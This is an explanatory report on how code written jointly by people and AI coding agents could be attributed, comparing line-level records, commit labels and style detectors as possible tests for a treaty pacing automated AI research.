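# Defining agent-authored code when people and AI agents edit together

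## How people and agents write code together, and why a treaty would need a definition

Agent-authored code is code written by an AI agent rather than a person. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, editing files, running the code, reading the errors and proposing a finished change. The definition is easy to apply to a program that an agent wrote alone, but much of the code at AI companies is harder to classify because people and agents write it together. For example, a person might choose the design, an agent might write most of the lines, the person might fix some of them, and a second agent might clean up the result.

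Who wrote such code matters to governments because some people want the option of limiting automated AI research, meaning work on building or improving AI systems that is done partly or fully by AI systems. A treaty with that purpose would have to distinguish automated work from ordinary work. It could classify each line of code, each saved change, or the work according to who made the decisions. It could also limit the agents, regardless of who wrote the code. The first two options depend heavily on the records that programmers already keep, which contain less than an outsider might expect.

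### What the records contain

Programmers keep code in plain text files, and each row of a file is called a line. Nearly all programmers track changes to these files with a program called Git. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96.65% of professional developers on the forum Stack Overflow use Git.

Git compares two versions of a file line by line and lists the differences in a diff, which marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. It has no sign for an altered line, so the old version appears as removed and the new version as added. In the sample project in Git's *Viewing the Commit History*, a programmer changes a version number from 0.1.0 to 0.1.1, and Git counts one deletion and one insertion. A complete rewrite of the line would give the same count.

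A commit is a saved set of changes. Git stores it with an identifier, an author's name and email address, a date and a short message. Programmers usually make their commits on a branch, a separate line of development where unfinished work doesn't affect the shared code. When the work is ready, they open a pull request, which is a proposal to add the branch's changes to the shared code. On GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting code, colleagues can then discuss the proposal line by line while automated tests run and the author sends corrections (GitHub, *About pull requests*). A merge adds the proposed changes to the shared code.

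Git fills in a commit's author field from a name and address that users type into their own settings and can override for any single commit. According to Git's manual, using a personal name is only a convention, and the name "has no effect on authentication". A second field, the committer, records who last applied the change, so if a maintainer applies a volunteer's fix, the volunteer is the author and the maintainer is the committer. Neither has to prove who they are. Only the person who uploads the commit to the server, whom Holtgrave and colleagues call the "pusher", has to log in. Programmers can add a cryptographic signature, but across some 50,000 important open-source projects, 95.4% of users had never signed a commit. A signature ties the commit only to the holder of a key, who may have written the code, pasted it or accepted it from a machine.

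The field also holds only one identity, so it can't record shared work. Programmers credit anyone else who took part in a trailer, a structured line at the end of the commit message such as "Co-authored-by". Some coding agents add a trailer that names themselves, and researchers who study agents rely heavily on these labels, which are easy to lose. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can replace its attribution with any text they like, and that users of another tool, Cursor, can switch theirs off. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting the assistant Copilot in three releases in a row. The lack of an agent label is therefore weak evidence that a human wrote the code in a commit.

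The command "git blame" shows, for every line of a file, the last commit that changed it, with the author's name and the date. The last person to change a line may not be the one who thought of it. When a programmer moves a function into a new file, git blame by default credits the commit that moved it. Git has an option that searches for where the code came from, and it can also skip commits that the user names and credit whoever changed the lines before. But the user has to know which commits to skip. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, lists the same problem as a known limit of provenance tracing in general, because a commit that only reformats code can be mistaken for the code's true origin.

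### Four kinds of mixed work

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review AI-written changes, describes authorship of a pull request as "no longer binary". It separates AI assistance, where a person controls the process and the AI helps, from AI authorship, where an AI system appears to have produced a substantial part of the change. Reviewers rarely know who produced each line, so they guess from descriptions, tests and the contributor's behaviour. At least four common arrangements fall between code that a person typed unaided and code that an agent produced unaided.

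The mildest form of collaboration is autocomplete, which suggests the next words or lines as a person types, and which the person accepts or rejects. An accepted suggestion looks like any other text. Programmers in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, had trouble telling AI-generated code from their own after the two had mixed, and one wanted a tool that would mark the handwritten sections. Telling them apart is harder still for an outsider. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines. It carried no agent label, and the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The maintainer didn't believe it and closed the request as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The available evidence does not settle who was right.

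In the second arrangement, an agent writes a draft and a person edits it. An agent can turn a written request into a finished pull request with little help, but the draft often changes afterwards. Horikawa and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests went through further changes, including bug fixes and adjustments to fit project conventions. That figure doesn't measure how much of the revision people typed themselves. Another study they cite found that people guided agents and enforced project conventions more often than they edited the code directly. A test based on the code's text could miss this guidance, because a person's instruction to an agent can change a whole design without the person writing any of the code.

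A person may also approve the agent's code without editing it. Their contribution is then a judgement, which may follow an afternoon of study or a glance, and may not be recorded. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a count by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. Some programmers presumably read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody looked at could be lower.

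In the fourth arrangement, an agent refactors code that people wrote, changing its names, layout or structure without changing what the program does. The ideas are still human, though the agent has changed how they are expressed. People also rework files that agents wrote, and how much they do so depends on what is counted. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Sawada and colleagues that followed 508 agent-generated files and found that people made 83.2% of all commits to them. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' own data, the same agent made 69.6% of the confirmed repairs to merged agent pull requests, and people made 27.4%. These results can both be true, since the first covers every commit to a file and the second covers only repairs within 30 days. Neither is a safe guide to what happens inside an AI company today, because both concern open-source projects and the merged pull requests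 in the second date from December 2024 to July 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology.

Researchers who sort thousands of real changes can't reconstruct how each one was made, so they rely on what people and tools declare. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) sorts changes into four groups: those with a machine-made label declaring AI generation, those from an agent or bot, those whose authors say in their own words that AI helped, and "pure-human" changes, which show none of these signs. A manual check of 150 pull requests found three (2%) where the sorting had missed AI involvement. That is a good result for declared use, but a manual check can hardly detect help that nobody mentioned, and the researchers rightly treat their AI share as a lower bound.

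### Five example changes

The rival definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. The five below are invented, and all are set in the codebase of a company that trains AI models.

1. A researcher writes 40 lines, 12 of them by accepting autocomplete suggestions.
2. An agent drafts 200 lines to a researcher's design. The researcher rewrites 50 of them and adds 30 more.
3. An agent picks a task and submits 400 lines. A person approves them unchanged.
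4. An agent, on a person's order, renames and reformats 600 lines that people wrote.
5. A researcher types one line, a training setting that an agent chose after running its own experiments.

The first four examples follow the arrangements above. Example 5 fits none of them, because the person did all the typing and the agent did the research. A training setting is a number such as the learning rate, which controls how far a model's internal values move at each step of training. A good setting can take many trial runs to find but only a few seconds to write down.

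If the company keeps ordinary Git records and nobody adds a trailer, Example 1 appears as 40 new lines by the researcher, with nothing to distinguish the 12 suggestions. Example 5 also appears as the researcher's work, with no record of the agent. Example 3 may appear under the agent's name if the agent has its own account. If the agent runs under a person's account and settings, the 400 lines are attributed to that person.

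In Example 2, the recorded authorship depends on when the work is committed, even though the finished file is the same. If the researcher makes a single commit at the end, the history shows 230 new lines by the researcher. If the agent first commits its draft under its own name, the history shows one commit with the agent's 200 lines and another in which the researcher removes 50 lines and adds 80. Git blame would then attribute 150 lines to the agent and 80 to the researcher.

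Example 4 produces the biggest diff of the five. If all 600 lines change, Git counts 600 deletions and 600 insertions. From then on, git blame attributes those lines to the agent's commit, even though people worked out their content, unless the user tells it to skip that commit. Example 5 produces the smallest diff, but it could easily matter most for the company's next model, and example 4 least.

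### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Until recently, none of this was much of a concern for diplomats. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

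Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the letter's signatories, reprints it in full in *Import AI 467*. The signatories start from the companies' own belief that they could be close to automating AI research. If they are, the signatories argue, capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and society may want the option to slow development. They say no company or country can easily slow down alone, because its competitors would carry on, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist yet. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

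The signatories want tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they call for neither a stop nor a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The word "treaty" doesn't appear in the letter. But a limit that binds companies in several countries needs some agreement among their governments, and an agreement on "automated AI development" needs a way to recognise it. Willison mentions that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code. It's unclear whether "with" covers example 1, or example 4, or only example 3, and an inspector would need to know which to decide whether a company broke a limit.

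The letter defines neither automated AI development nor agent-authored code. In a long analysis of the proposal, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. Its open questions include which research activities a limit should cover, and whether to select them by their speed or by the kind of capability they develop. IFP suggests setting thresholds for the activities most likely to cause severe harm, and redirecting computing power and staff once a company crosses one. Such a rule might not require determining whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

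*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a broader definition. It counts as automated any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development, and it deliberately does not separate AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them, because real workflows mix the two. This is sensible for a workshop report, but as a legal test it would cover all five examples, including the 12 lines of autocomplete, provided that the AI did speed up the work. It might also miss some agents, since the same report mentions a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down in some cases. A company could therefore dispute whether AI had sped up the work on any given commit.

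So the letter and these two policy reports contain no ready-made definition of agent-authored code. None of them is a treaty text, and drafters elsewhere may have written a definition.

### Slowing progress and keeping control

Toner and colleagues describe two ways in which automating research raises the risks of AI: people lose some of their ability to understand and control the research, and they have less time to respond as capabilities improve. IFP describes the same two. A government could therefore restrict automated research either to slow AI progress or to keep people in control of the research, and a rule that does well on one aim can do badly on the other.

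Example 2 shows how concerns about control and speed can differ. The researcher designed the change, reworked a quarter of the draft and probably understands the result, so someone who cares about control has little to object to. Someone who wants to slow progress may object a good deal if the agent turned three days of work into one. Example 3 is a problem on both counts because the agent also chose the task. Example 5 is also a problem on both counts, despite its single human-written line, because the agent saved the researcher a series of experiments and the researcher may not know why the chosen setting is better. In example 4, the agent saves some tedious work and hardly affects who directs the research.

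Slowing research and making sure people understand it also require different remedies. If a treaty required a person to understand and accept every change, a rich company could hire more reviewers and keep most of its speed. If the treaty instead capped the computing power available to agents, research would slow down, but people wouldn't necessarily understand the remaining work any better. Supporters of pacing don't all mean a slowdown from today's rate. Under IFP's version, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do now.

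Ways of assigning authorship also differ in whether they address speed or control. Counting agent-written lines or commits measures output, which is somewhat related to speed and much less to control. Asking who chose the goal and the method comes closer to measuring control, but requires evidence that Git doesn't record. Direct limits on agents can address speed without determining who wrote the code.

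A good deal of AI research also never takes the form of code. Toner and colleagues divide the work roughly into engineers' tasks, such as implementing an experiment and fixing bugs, and scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which experiments deserve computing power. An authorship test on code covers the engineers' tasks far better than the scientists' tasks, which is why example 5 is so awkward. Some of the output is also too large for any reviewer to read closely. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop that they had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises during training, which was far more than they could have made alone.

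## Attributing code line by line

Line attribution assigns each line of code to a person, an agent or both. Its supporters like it because it can count a mixed commit as partly AI, while a coarser unit has to count the whole commit as either human or AI. For example, if a person typed 28 lines of a commit and accepted 12 suggested lines, the commit can count as 30% AI.

A company can also total lines over a file, a month or a whole codebase, and an inspector can compare the total with last year's or with a competitor's. This suits a treaty, which would probably need a number, such as a cap on the agents' share of new lines or a level above which a company has to report. Anthropic and Google already publish shares of AI-written code, though those shares may not track the speed of research.

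Git's own records can't show how many lines an agent wrote. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) points out that git blame can show that someone modified a line, but not whether a human, an AI or both did it. A count by line therefore needs extra data, which a tool has to save during editing.

### Recording authorship during editing

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for line-by-line attribution data. Cursor, which makes the coding tool of the same name, released version 0.1.0 in January 2026 as a request for comments. Under the proposal, a coding tool that changes code saves a record of the files, the AI conversations that contributed to each file, and the ranges of lines each conversation produced, such as lines 42 to 67. The record can also name the model and link to the conversation.

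Each range can carry one of four labels. "Human" means a developer wrote the code directly, and "AI" means an AI generated it. "Mixed" covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. "Unknown" means the tool can't determine the code's origin.

Line numbers go out of date quickly. If someone inserts ten lines at the top of a file, line 42 becomes line 52. The numbers in a trace record therefore refer to the file as it stood when the tool made the record. To find out who wrote a line in the current file, a tool runs blame to find the commit that last changed the line, looks up the trace for that commit and file, and then finds the range that contains the line. The search stops at the most recent change, so it has the same weakness as blame with reformatted code such as example 4.

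A record can also include a content hash, a short code computed from the text of a range. The same text always gives the same hash, so a tool can recognise a block of code after someone moves it to another file. Changing even one character changes the hash, so the tool can't recognise edited code this way. Cursor's examples use a fast hash function that offers little protection against deliberate forgery, which hardly matters to a team tracking its own work but would matter to an inspector.

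Cursor's proposal lets tool builders decide where to store the records and what to do when programmers merge branches or rebase, which means replaying commits on top of a newer version of the code. A valid record doesn't have to name the model, or even the commit it describes. The proposal does specify that if an agent writes a script that generates code, the code counts as the agent's.

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, is a working system of this kind. In example 2, the agent writes its 200 lines by calling an editing tool. Each call triggers a small program that compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as AI-authored. Git AI calls this saved comparison a checkpoint. The researcher then rewrites 50 lines and adds 30, and the next checkpoint marks those 80 as human-authored. When the researcher commits the work, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a note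 that maps line ranges to agent sessions, and attaches the note to the commit without changing the commit message.

Git attaches each note to a specific commit, so the new commits that a rebase creates would normally lack the notes. Git AI copies the notes to the new commits, usually within a tenth of a second. Its known gaps include renaming files with `git mv` and rewriting history in bulk. It can also miss lines when an agent uses shell commands to edit several codebases at once.

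A more basic limit is that code effectively counts as human by default. Git AI marks the code that supported agents report as theirs and treats changes made between agent runs as the person's own. Code that someone pastes from a chatbot in a web browser would presumably count as human, as would the training setting in example 5. An honest company could tolerate some error of this kind, but a company close to a legal limit would have a reason to move work into channels its recorder misses.

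Git AI's ownership may also become a problem. According to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026 to help show what its coding agent Codex is worth to customers. The project's website now describes Git AI as part of OpenAI. Relying on Git AI for a treaty would mean measuring OpenAI with its own tool. The code is open, though, so outsiders could inspect it or maintain a separate version.

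### Three rules for an edited line

Even with good records, we still need a rule for deciding who wrote the 50 lines that the agent drafted and the researcher rewrote. The last-editor rule credits whoever changed a line most recently. It is easy to apply because git blame works the same way, and a reasonable argument for it is that the last person to rework a line could have thrown it out. But it gives a lot of weight to trivial edits. If a person adds a space to the end of every line an agent wrote, the rule counts all of those lines as human-written, and a short script could do this to an entire codebase.

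The first-origin rule credits whoever first wrote a line, however much it has changed since, so adding spaces to the line no longer changes who gets credit. But an agent could replace the contents of an old human-written file bit by bit, and the file would still count as human-written. The rule is also harder to apply, because Git doesn't record which new line replaced which old one, and a tool has to match them by similarity.

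The remaining option is a separate mixed class for lines that both a person and an AI contributed to. The tool whogitit, which works with Claude Code, uses such a class for AI-generated lines that a person later modifies. It identifies these lines by comparing the file before the AI's edit, the file after it, and the version the person commits.

The table applies the three rules to the five example changes. It shows the share of lines each rule credits to AI and, for the mixed-class rule, the full split.

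| Example | Last editor | First origin | Mixed class (AI / mixed / human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autocomplete, 40 lines | 30% | 30% | 30 / 0 / 70 |
| 2. Edited draft, 230 lines | 65% | 87% | 65 / 22 / 13 |
| 3. Approved unchanged, 400 lines | 100% | 100% | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 4. Agent reformats human code, 600 lines | 100% | 0% | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| 5. Typed training setting, 1 line | 0% | 0% | 0 / 0 / 100 |
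| All five, 1,271 lines | 91% | 48% | 44 / 51 / 5 |

In example 2, the last-editor rule attributes 150 of the 230 lines to the agent, and the first-origin rule attributes 200. A treaty could tolerate that gap. In example 4, the same two rules attribute 100% and 0% of the lines to the agent. Because that change is also the largest, it dominates the total, and the same facts produce an AI share for the whole set of 91% under the last-editor rule and 48% under the first-origin rule. A company could therefore exceed or stay under a 50% cap depending on which rule is used.

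Autocomplete is AI but isn't an agent, so a treaty limited to agents would count the researcher's 12 accepted suggestions in example 1 as human and put the change at 0%. All three rules also put example 5 at 0%, although an agent did the research behind it, because they are based on who produced the text.

### How AI companies count their code

The best-explained company figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how far the company has automated its own work. As of May 2026, Claude had authored more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code.

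A footnote explains why the two numbers differ. The leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, so it excludes experimental code that was never merged. This omission is serious for a treaty on AI research, because a researcher may test an idea with code that nobody intends to keep.

The 80% figure is conservative for two further reasons. Anthropic's attribution system has gaps, so it misses some of Claude's lines. The remaining 20% also includes auto-generated code, which ordinary programs produce from templates or specifications, so it isn't all human-written. As an illustration, if half of that 20% were auto-generated, Claude would have written 80 of every 90 lines composed by a person or an AI, or 89%.

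The footnote doesn't specify how to count a line that Claude drafted and an engineer changed. That choice could change the figure by many points if engineers edit a lot, as it does in example 2, but it would make little difference if they mostly accept Claude's work unchanged.

Google's figures come with less explanation. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (Semafor, 2026) gives earlier figures of 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025. A few months before Pichai's statement, Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent company Alphabet, had used different wording, telling investors that about 50% of the code was "written by coding agents" and then reviewed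 by engineers, according to Computer Weekly.

"AI-generated" would normally include autocomplete, and "written by coding agents" would not. The two executives may have been loosely describing the same measurement, since both give about 50% for late 2025. If they were using different definitions, the rise to 75% partly reflects the change of definition. Anyone applying a treaty that covered only agents would need to know which explanation is right. In the statements as reported, neither executive says whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes.

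OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable share. OpenAI (2026) reports that its main codebase and the demands on it grew "at a staggering pace" over the past year, so it built a new storage system called Pando. Pando is compatible with Git, but other companies are moving further away from Git. *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) covers a discussion of Anthropic's system, Scion, which represents changes differently from Git. Rojas (2026), in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*, describes an AI lab that replaced Git across its entire codebase after daily merges passed 30,000.

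These changes affect line attribution tools. Git AI stores its records as notes on Git commits. Agent Trace's field for the version control system accepts only four values, all publicly available systems, so a lab with its own system would have to leave the field blank or extend the format. Engineers could solve this, but an inspector couldn't assume that the companies most relevant to a treaty have the records that work for open-source projects.

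### Guessing authorship from the code itself

If the records are missing, an inspector might hope to recognise AI-written lines by their style. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this. It starts with 4,814 Python files from a collection published in 2019, before AI could have written them. A language model picked out meaningful pieces of code, replaced them with comments describing what the missing code should do, and then wrote new code from the comments. The researchers asked it to replace between 10% and 100% of the code, and left a tenth of the files untouched so that a detector couldn't assume every file contained AI code.

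Patterson and colleagues repeated the process with three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120b, which gave them 2.8 million lines, 17% of them written by AI. They compared each new file with the original and labeled lines kept from the original as human and new lines as AI. This is close to a last-editor rule and has no class for mixed lines.

The researchers then ran two existing detectors. DroidDetect is a classifier trained on samples of human and AI code. AIGCode Detector makes small changes to code and measures how much they lower the probability a language model assigns to it, on the theory that the probability drops more for AI text than for human text. The researchers scored both detectors with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged lines that are AI-written) with recall (the share of AI-written lines that are flagged). A perfect detector scores 1. The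 best score was 0.56 for single lines and 0.48 for chunks, which are runs of consecutive lines by the same author.

The detailed results are worse than the headline result. Among the more substantial lines in the GPT-OSS-120b data, DroidDetect found 99% of the AI-written lines, but only 27% of the lines it flagged were AI-written. This would be expected if it flagged almost every line. AIGCode Detector's best line score came on lines that the researchers class as trivial, such as brackets, blank lines and simple comments.

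The detector's scores also seem to be averages over the human and AI classes. In one test it has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.53 and an F1 of 0.43, but the F1 for a single class always lies between its precision and recall. A coin toss would get an average recall of 0.5, and the detector's best result on single lines was 0.57.

The benchmark covers only Python, uses old source files and relies on models well behind today's best. Better detectors may well appear, but a single line carries very little evidence of its author. Thousands of programs contain the line "return None", and it looks the same whoever typed it. If one of the models reproduced a human line exactly, the benchmark would label the line human. Git AI's developers reject detection altogether, calling it an "anti-pattern", a programmer's term for a tempting but bad solution. Agents report to Git AI which lines they wrote,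 and it records them without inferring authorship.

Asking programmers afterwards which code they wrote isn't a reliable way to attribute it. Some developers in *Choose Your Own Adventure* struggled to separate their own code from the AI's, even though they had been present when it was written. Keeping a record by hand isn't reliable either. Another developer in the study tried to manage the AI's changes by committing after each one, but found this annoying and often forgot. The interviews covered only eight people, so they don't show how common these problems are, but someone who merges thousands of lines a week may well do no better.

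### How much code is mixed

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public collection of line records. It contains almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents on more than 700 public codebases. The programmers had installed a tool that logs each session and identifies which lines in each commit came from the agent. On average, agents wrote 55.3% of the committed lines.

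Few sessions were close to that average. In 41% of sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code. In another 25%, people wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code or finding bugs. The remaining 34% fell in between. The share of sessions with nearly all agent-written code grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

Agents also produce many lines that never reach a commit. To measure this, Baumann and colleagues replayed every agent edit, tagged each line as the agent's or as already present, and compared the result with what the programmer committed. In the September 2026 data, 59.4% of the agents' output survived. People deleted 29.8% before committing, and agents overwrote about 8% themselves, which leaves roughly 3% that people rewrote directly. The survival rate was 44.3% in the first release in April, but the two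 releases cover different mixes of projects and agents, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

The sample is far from perfect because the programmers volunteered, about 16% of the sessions come from the codebase of the company that makes the logging tool, and none of the data comes from inside a private company. The survival figures use only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match cleanly to commits, and they exclude sessions in which people wrote all the code. Matching by line can also miss borrowed ideas. When the researchers checked 100 deleted pieces of agent code by hand, eight had reappeared in the commit, altered to varying degrees.

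Even so, line records show agent-written code that ordinary project histories don't. *Between the Commits* examined the 205 codebases in the first SWE-chat release and found that the median share of AI-authored commits was 0%. Its count covers each project's whole history, including the years before coding agents, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that commit labels miss much of what agents write.

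The SWE-chat figures also bear on the main objection to a mixed class, that it will eventually include most of the code. People and agents edit each other's work, so after a few years hardly any line in a busy codebase will have had only one kind of author. A category that contains nearly everything can't support a limit. In the five examples, mixed lines already make up 51% of the total.

A defender of the mixed class can reply that people rewrite few agent lines and mostly keep or delete them. The 3% in SWE-chat is small enough that a treaty could count it either way. In the examples, 600 of the 650 mixed lines come from example 4, in which an agent changed only names and layout. If such mechanical edits didn't change a line's label, those 600 lines would stay human and the mixed share would fall from 51% to 4%. The last-editor and first-origin rules would then give similar shares, 44%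 and 48%. Git AI already applies part of this idea, since an agent's lines stay labeled as the agent's after someone runs a formatter, a program that tidies layout.

The defender can add that a mixed class keeps information that the other rules discard. A company could report its AI share as a range, counting mixed lines as AI code only in the upper figure. In example 2, the range is 65% to 87%. A regulator can use the lower figure if they think human editing matters, or the upper if they care only about how much the agent contributed.

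This works well for freshly committed code but less well for old code, because SWE-chat tracks agents' lines only up to the commit, and its survival figures don't show how many human lines agents altered. A mixed class also needs a minimum edit size, which Agent Trace doesn't set. Under Cursor's definition, correcting one letter makes AI output mixed. Because a tool may label a long range of lines as a single block, that correction could change the label of a whole file.

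## Attributing whole commits and pull requests

Commit attribution assigns a whole commit or pull request to a person or an agent. It is coarser than counting lines, but it matches how programmers already work. Reviewers accept or reject a pull request as a whole, and some projects require a person to sign for every commit. The method needs only one label per change, which many agents already add, rather than a record of who typed what.

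Barazany (2026), who leads AI work at the payments company Nayax, argues in *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code* that commits are also a better measure of output than lines. Barazany points out that coding tools usually report how many AI-written lines a programmer accepted, which made sense when people accepted autocomplete suggestions one at a time. But an agent's lines all count as accepted as soon as it writes them, even if the programmer later discards them all. Two programmers can also write very different numbers of lines for the same task, whereas a commit is supposed to hold one finished piece of work.

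Commits also vary in size. In the open-source commits that Horikawa and colleagues collected, the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median human commit changed 21. If a company had equal numbers of agent and human commits at those sizes, agents would account for 50% of the commits and 74% of the changed lines. But counting commits does keep a single reformatting job from dominating the total, because example 4 counts as one change instead of 600 lines.

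### How agents label their work

An agent can appear in a commit's author field or in a trailer. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), the Copilot coding agent is the author of every commit it makes, and the person who gave it the task is the co-author. Each commit also links to the agent's session log, which an auditor could read to find out why the agent made the change.

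Claude Code does the reverse. It works under the programmer's own account, so its commits list the programmer as the author and Claude in a "Co-Authored-By" trailer. A count based only on the author field would credit Copilot's commits to an agent and Claude Code's to people, even if the two agents did identical work.

Neither label shows how much the agent contributed. Spinellis (2026), in *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, proposes a more detailed set of labels for the end of the commit message. They record the tool, the model, a summary of the prompts and the AI's role, chosen from a list of nine that includes code suggestion, code generation, code transformation and analysis. These roles would distinguish example 1 (code suggestion), example 3 (code generation) and example 4 (code transformation). Example 5 could be labeled "analysis", even though the agent never edited the file.

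Spinellis wants the labels to help teams trace faults and judge whether AI is worth its cost. Bots would add them automatically, but other programmers would have to add them by hand or automate the job themselves. Programmers could leave out items that don't apply.

### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

The Linux kernel project tried a compulsory label for AI-assisted changes in 2026. Under its original rule, in the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an "Assisted-by" trailer named the agent and the model that helped with a change. The contributor added a "Signed-off-by" trailer to certify their right to submit the code. Agents could not add a sign-off because only a human can legally certify this. The person who signed had to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

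This division is sensible, since one trailer records who helped and the other records who is answerable. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a similar practice for human contributions, in which a maintainer who adopts someone else's fix keeps the original author's name on it and becomes answerable for merging it. But a treaty couldn't use the sign-off to test authorship. Every properly submitted kernel commit has a human sign-off, so the test would put the agents' share at zero no matter how much they wrote.

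In July 2026, Corbet (2026) posted *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, a patch that shortened the rule's disclosure trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM" (for large language model) because naming specific products gave their makers free advertising. Corbet also mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the trailers before applying patches. The kernel documentation then adopted the shorter form.

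Other developers wanted to drop the requirement. Hildenbrand (2026), in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, complained that a missing trailer left reviewers unsure whether anyone had used an LLM, and that a trailer didn't tell them how the LLM had been used. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the requirement in the same discussion. He wanted to know which patches involved an LLM so that he could review them accordingly, and he said he could ask contributors he suspected of leaving out the trailer.

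By October Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). About 10% of the 18,533 commits in the forthcoming Linux 7.3 carried the trailer, and developers believed real use was much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. The kernel documentation no longer mentions the trailer, though it keeps the rule on human sign-off.

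Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they now suggest putting this information in the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches, instead of the changelog that stays with each commit. LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether an LLM introduced a particular defect. An inspector with only the Git history would have the same problem.

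The kernel's experience is good evidence against relying on a large, loosely organized group of contributors to comply voluntarily. It is weaker evidence about an AI company, which controls its employees' tools and could make its agents add a label to every commit.

### Any agent content or mostly agent content

A label also needs a threshold, which the kernel's rule never clearly set. During the July debate, one kernel developer asked how much LLM help made the trailer necessary, and contrasted a patch an LLM wrote in one go with one an LLM wrote and a person then carefully reviewed. A treaty could count a commit as agent-authored if it contains any agent content, or only if agents wrote more than half of it.

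Example 1 counts as human under both thresholds because autocomplete isn't an agent. If the treaty covered all AI tools, the 12 accepted lines would make the whole commit AI-authored under the "any" threshold, as would a single accepted line. Under the "mostly" threshold, the commit would still count as human because AI wrote only 30% of it. Example 2 counts as agent-authored under both thresholds if the researcher commits the finished work once.

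These answers change when programmers divide or combine the work differently. Many teams squash their commits, combining all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it. The table shows some of the possibilities, with each line credited to its last editor.

| What the commits contain | Any agent content | Mostly agent content |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Human | Human (0 of 40 lines) |
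| Example 2, one commit | Agent | Agent (150 of 230 lines) |
| Example 2, with the draft and the revision committed separately | One agent, one human | One agent, one human |
| Examples 1 and 2 combined | Agent | Agent (150 of 270 lines) |
| Example 2 combined with 80 human lines from another task | Agent | Human (150 of 310 lines) |

Combining examples 1 and 2 makes the researcher's 40 lines part of an agent-authored commit. Under the "mostly" threshold, combining example 2 with 80 lines of unrelated human code makes the agent's 150 lines part of a human-authored commit.

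Squashing can greatly change a company's total without changing any of the code. Suppose a pull request contains ten commits of equal size, and an agent wrote one of them. Before squashing, agents account for 10% of the commits under either threshold. Afterwards there is one commit, and the agents' share is 100% under the "any" threshold and 0% under the "mostly" threshold.

A company could exploit this without falsifying anything. Under the "any" threshold, it could put its agents' work into a few huge commits and split its employees' work into many small ones. Counting merged pull requests instead of commits would remove the effect of squashing, but companies can split and combine pull requests too. Some commits also reach the shared code without a pull request, as Horikawa and colleagues point out.

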